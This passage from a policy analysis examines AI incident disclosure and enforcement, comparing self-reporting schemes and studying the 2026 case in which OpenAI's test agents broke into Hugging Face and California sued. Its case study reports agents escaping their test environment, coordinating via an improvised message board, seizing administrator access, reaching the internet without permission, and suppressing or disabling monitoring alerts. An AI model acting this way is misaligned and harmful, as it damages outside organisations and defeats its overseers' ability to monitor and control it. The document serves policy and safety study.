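The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might have concluded that its tool falls outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell which of these is true.

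The audits that employers did publish had suspiciously good results. They report an impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, and nearly all the published audits reported ratios above that. Employers may have good tools, but an employer with a ratio of 0.7 has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it, since publishing the figure would give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim. The rules also leave employers room to improve a result. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they may exclude some historical data from an audit as long as they disclose the choice.

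The penalty for not publishing looks small compared with the cost of a discrimination suit. It is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, but each day can count as a separate violation, so a year of not publishing could in theory cost over $500,000. In practice, the city relied on complaints and received almost none. When New York State's comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025, the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

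This is the closest parallel to the disclosures that Charnock and colleagues propose. The figures concern an AI system, the law requires employers to publish them but does not require a particular result, and plaintiffs can use a bad figure. California's SB 53 leaves developers similar discretion over what counts as extensive internal use. The parallel is weaker on detection, because applicants rarely know whether software rejected them and the city had thousands of employers to watch, whereas a regulator of the most advanced AI has only a few companies.

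### When early reporting paid

Early reporting brought clear benefits where the rule was definite, there was a real chance of being caught, a penalty reduction was stated in advance, and whoever received the report could grant that reduction or make another party honor it. The table compares the main schemes with California's AI law.

| Scheme | Is it clear what to report? | Would it come out anyway? | What does a prompt reporter get? | Can the recipient deliver it? |
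|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA Audit Policy | Yes, violations of environmental law | Often, through inspections | No penalty for seriousness | Yes, for federal penalties |
| DOJ policy | Yes, crimes | Sometimes, through whistleblowers or the press | No prosecution | Yes, but other agencies can still fine |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Yes, inadvertent violations and hazards | Sometimes, through radar and controllers | No fine or suspension | Yes, because the FAA honours NASA's slip |
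| New York City's hiring law | No, employers judge whether it applies | Rarely | Nothing | Not applicable |
| California's SB 53, for internal use | Partly, since developers judge what is extensive | Sometimes, through leaks and accidents | Nothing guaranteed | No, the office that receives summaries does not set fines |

The evidence isn't enough to tell which of the four matters most, because the successful schemes have nearly all of them and New York City's has almost none. Short and Toffel found that both inspections and immunity prompted reports, which suggests that a discount would achieve little without detection. Selection also affects all of this evidence. The EPA's best reporters already had clean records, so a similar scheme for AI might attract only the developers that least need it.

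California could reduce the penalties for developers that report their own breaches by copying aviation's receipt system. Its Office of Emergency Services would give a developer a dated receipt for a prompt and accurate report, and the attorney general would commit in advance to waive the fine for an inadvertent breach that the developer had fixed. A developer whose experts had reviewed 60% of the changes instead of the promised 100% could then report the shortfall without being fined $1 million. The receipt would not help a developer whose concerning use broke no rule. These industries offer no model for that case because their regulators have never had to offer immunity for legal conduct.

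## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 as a test case

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and California sued OpenAI on November 16. The lawsuit is weak evidence that disclosure leads to enforcement, because the agents had already harmed Hugging Face, and Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack, before OpenAI disclosed anything.

### From the attack to the lawsuit

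Between July 11 and July 13, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills took over parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for the answers to their test. About 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement. On July 16, the company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but that it didn't yet know whose system it was.

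OpenAI and California give different accounts of how OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual account activity in its research systems. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called Hugging Face, whose investigation had found traces of OpenAI's systems. The California Attorney General alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's report gives a more detailed, dated account, but even by that account, the company took nine days to connect its agents to the break-in.

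In its first post about the attack, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible, called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a full report. The company said its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment" and didn't mention that staff had seen warning signs since May. Investigators may not have connected those signs to the attack by then.

Within two days, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a developer to throttle or shut down its most powerful models. They cited the attack, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026) points out that their draft was dated July 13, before either company had disclosed anything. The bill's reporting requirement excludes events during structured testing, so it probably wouldn't have covered this attack.

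Others wanted OpenAI to disclose more. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called for "far more details" (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). A few days later, Hugging Face published a 23-page account and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its post (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked, had told the public much more than OpenAI had, although OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's account and was still conducting its own review.

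Fifteen state attorneys general then wrote to OpenAI, relying on facts that were already public. They demanded that it preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop this kind of testing until it could show that the tests were safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* suggests that the company may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. It also states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, although the model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Alabama, one of the fifteen states, also subpoenaed the company.

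In August, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53, which had not required it to report the attack. On August 26, it published its technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same day. California announced its own investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. By the time California sued, OpenAI also faced the FTC's inquiry and the nonprofits' suit.

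### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's August report gives unusually detailed evidence on whether finding a problem early prevents an incident, because staff noticed parts of the problem several times before the agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Failed to make its significance clear to the leaders who later handled the July 5 incident |
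| June 27 | Agents probing OpenAI's research network during a hacking test | Investigated, and advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | Signs that agents had administrator-level control of a shared service, which had failed the night before | Took the service offline, blocked known weaknesses and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual account activity in the research systems | Began stopping the tests, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

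OpenAI received three warnings, 46, 14 and six days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. It had time to prevent the attack, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests connected the warnings. On July 5, responders treated the problem mainly as a security breach in one service. They repaired it, and the agents were back on the internet the day after testing resumed.

After a developer notices a concerning use, someone therefore has to understand it, tell a person who can stop it, and check that the fix worked. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals. It now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A rule like that might well have stopped the June test.

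OpenAI also concluded that a system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company already used such monitoring on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to make its monitors better at recognising this behaviour. An extra alert would have helped only if staff had responded to it better than they did to the earlier ones.

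Stopping the tests in June would probably have cost OpenAI much less than the attack did. After the attack, the company paused some of the training of its latest models, kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security and safety work. It reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It hasn't published a figure, but stopping would have meant only a few weeks without one hacking test. This supports the claim that a developer gains by fixing a problem in time.

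It is harder to tell whether early disclosure would have helped. On July 6, OpenAI told the maker of the shared software about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had exploited. The disclosure was prompt, but it concerned the software, not the agents. The vendor could fix the flaw without asking why agents that were supposed to work separately were leaving each other messages. An evaluator who heard about the messages in June might have asked that question and persuaded OpenAI to stop the tests, although OpenAI's own staff had the same information and let the tests continue.

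### What California alleges

California is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It alleges that they violated the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

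As part of the case, the California Attorney General says that before the attack OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state calls such assurances misleading because OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during testing and "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. In its August report, OpenAI did not accept that anyone had been misled, but it had already acknowledged the reduced safeguards and the missed signs, which made its earlier assurances easier to challenge.

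The state also relies on a gap between what OpenAI told officials and what it told the public. OpenAI acknowledged to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If the total was 81, OpenAI had disclosed one third of the incidents and left 54 undisclosed. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) overstates the gap in its headline by describing all 81 as hidden.

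The count doesn't measure how serious the incidents were. Losing control could mean that an agent opened a forbidden web page, or that hundreds of agents attacked a company. OpenAI might have published the 27 worst cases and left out dozens of trivial ones, which would be a reasonable way to inform the public. It might also have left out serious ones. The state describes attacks on foreign government databases containing health information and on databases of code that many applications use, but the headline figures don't show how many of the undisclosed incidents were like these.

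OpenAI itself supplied the larger number, and the attorney general then put it in a public complaint. Disclosing the number privately to a regulator therefore gave the company little lasting protection. A developer that tells regulators more than it publishes, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, should assume that a regulator may later make the unpublished information public.

The third complaint is about how OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas. The attorney general alleges that the company sent public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, with high-level descriptions of selected incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing its investigations. As with Cruise, officials objected to an incomplete account as well as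 the original harm.

California goes further than Charnock and colleagues predicted by treating the lack of detail itself as a reason to sue. But the state filed its complaint less than seven weeks after the September 30 subpoena, and companies routinely negotiate over how much they must hand over and what they may redact. A partial answer at that point could be stonewalling or part of an ordinary negotiation.

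The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. It also wants the company to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on how a judge counts violations. With invented counts:

- If each of 81 losses of control were one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be 81 × 2 × $2,500 = $405,000.
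- If each of one million misled Californians were one violation by each defendant, it would be 1,000,000 × 2 × $2,500 = $5 billion.

The first sum would hardly matter to OpenAI, but the second could. Claims that a developer misled the public could therefore cost it more than claims about individual incidents. A court order could also put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since it might restrict how the company tests its models while its rivals carried on as before.

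### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer had identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He called the company's work since the attack extensive and transparent, and said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. He added that OpenAI took the problem seriously and would keep sharing information with the attorney general.

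Some evidence supports his claim that the problem is common. Johnson notes that METR testified to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. Anthropic also found that Claude had broken into other companies. But a widespread weakness can still be unlawful, and the scale of the Hugging Face attack gave California an obvious reason to start with OpenAI.

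OpenAI also had a reason to reduce the safeguards. It wanted to measure the most its models could do, to decide what protections they would need before release. When a model refuses to hack during a test, the tester learns little about what it could do if someone got around the refusal. This explains why OpenAI ran the tests but not why the test environment was so weakly monitored.

The company also disclosed much more than SB 53 required. Its August report gives the dates when staff missed warnings and describes failures that outsiders might never have discovered. OpenAI allowed two outside organisations to investigate the models' behaviour and brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. Pusateri did not address the gap between the 27 public incidents and the more than 80 that OpenAI acknowledged to the state in his statement. That gap is the part of the complaint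 that is hardest to reconcile with his description of the company as transparent.

No court has yet tested these allegations. A defendant in a California civil case normally has 30 days to respond after being served, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

### Whether disclosure caused the enforcement

OpenAI probably could not have kept its role secret, because Hugging Face had already found traces of OpenAI's systems. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, when detection is that likely, even a small reduction in the penalty for those who report gives them a lower expected penalty than if they stay silent. A developer whose agents work unsupervised for days without harming anyone is much less likely to be found out, because nobody outside the company is looking for them.

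The attorneys general used what OpenAI published. Without its July post, the fifteen states would have had to wait for Hugging Face or the police to identify the attacker, which might have taken weeks. Disclosure therefore brought enforcement forward, but officials acted because of the attack. The effect of OpenAI's later disclosures on its legal exposure is much less clear, because nobody knows what California would have demanded if the company had published nothing after July.

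OpenAI's later disclosures are a better test of the argument about disclosing concerning uses. In early October, it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. As Boone describes them, both disclosures concerned weaknesses OpenAI had found in its own oversight, not an attack on an outsider. Boone reports that California's attorney general cited both in the lawsuit as evidence of danger.

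This is the clearest sign so far that a developer can face legal consequences for disclosing weak oversight of internal use. It does not show that such a disclosure can start an enforcement action, because California had already opened its investigation. The state might also have sued without either document. But a developer under investigation now has good reason to expect that officials will read its safety research as potential evidence.

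A fair test would compare three developers that found similar weaknesses at similar times. One would find its weakness before it harmed anyone, fix it and disclose it fully. Another would fix it and say nothing, and the third would wait for an incident. Researchers would also need to know how severe each weakness was and how much each company had cooperated with officials. They would need to follow all three for years, because a lawsuit can end in a large penalty, a small settlement or nothing.

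Anthropic is the closest comparison, since it disclosed Claude's break-ins and California has sued OpenAI but not Anthropic. But Anthropic's incidents affected three companies and included nothing like the 700-agent attack on Hugging Face. It is also not known what California has asked Anthropic or how the company answered. The different outcomes could reflect how much each company disclosed, how much harm its agents did, or where the attorney general chose to start.

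The comparison leaves out developers that stayed silent and were never exposed. Suppose ten developers have equally serious incidents. Four disclose them, and a state sues two of the four. The other six stay silent, but a leak exposes one, and the state sues it. An observer wouldn't know that the other five had incidents. Silence would therefore look twice as risky as disclosure, since the state sued the only developer known to have stayed silent and half of those that disclosed. In fact, it sued only one of the six silent developers, or about 17%.

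A ruling could decide California's nuisance and deception claims separately. If a judge rejected the nuisance claim but found that OpenAI had misled the public, other developers would learn that unsupported assurances carried more legal risk than the tests themselves. If the judge accepted the nuisance claim, developers would know that even full, prompt disclosure might not protect them from liability for what their agents did. A settlement might leave both claims undecided.

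### Signs of more or less openness

OpenAI has continued to publish since the state began investigating. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described another pause in training and evaluation, from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company reported that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An outside evaluator could test these claims, so legal caution has evidently not made all of OpenAI's disclosures vague.

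On the day California sued, OpenAI also announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release, according to Mills. The lawsuit itself can't have prompted this, because an arrangement with four organisations takes time to negotiate, but the investigation or the commitments that leading developers had made in September might have. Monitoring only during pre-release testing would also leave out models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, such as the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

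There is no clear sign yet that the suit has made other developers more secretive. When Anthropic withheld METR's unredacted report from the British committee chair in December, the reasons it gave did not include the risk of being sued. But California had filed its complaint less than three weeks earlier, and if a developer leaves something out of a future report, the public may never find out.

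The complaint could affect what developers count as well as what they publish. OpenAI could give California a total because it had reviewed its records and classified incidents as losses of control. A company that never did this would have no total to report, and a state would find no gap between its private and public figures. For now, the framework that Pusateri described should lead OpenAI to identify more of these incidents, not fewer.
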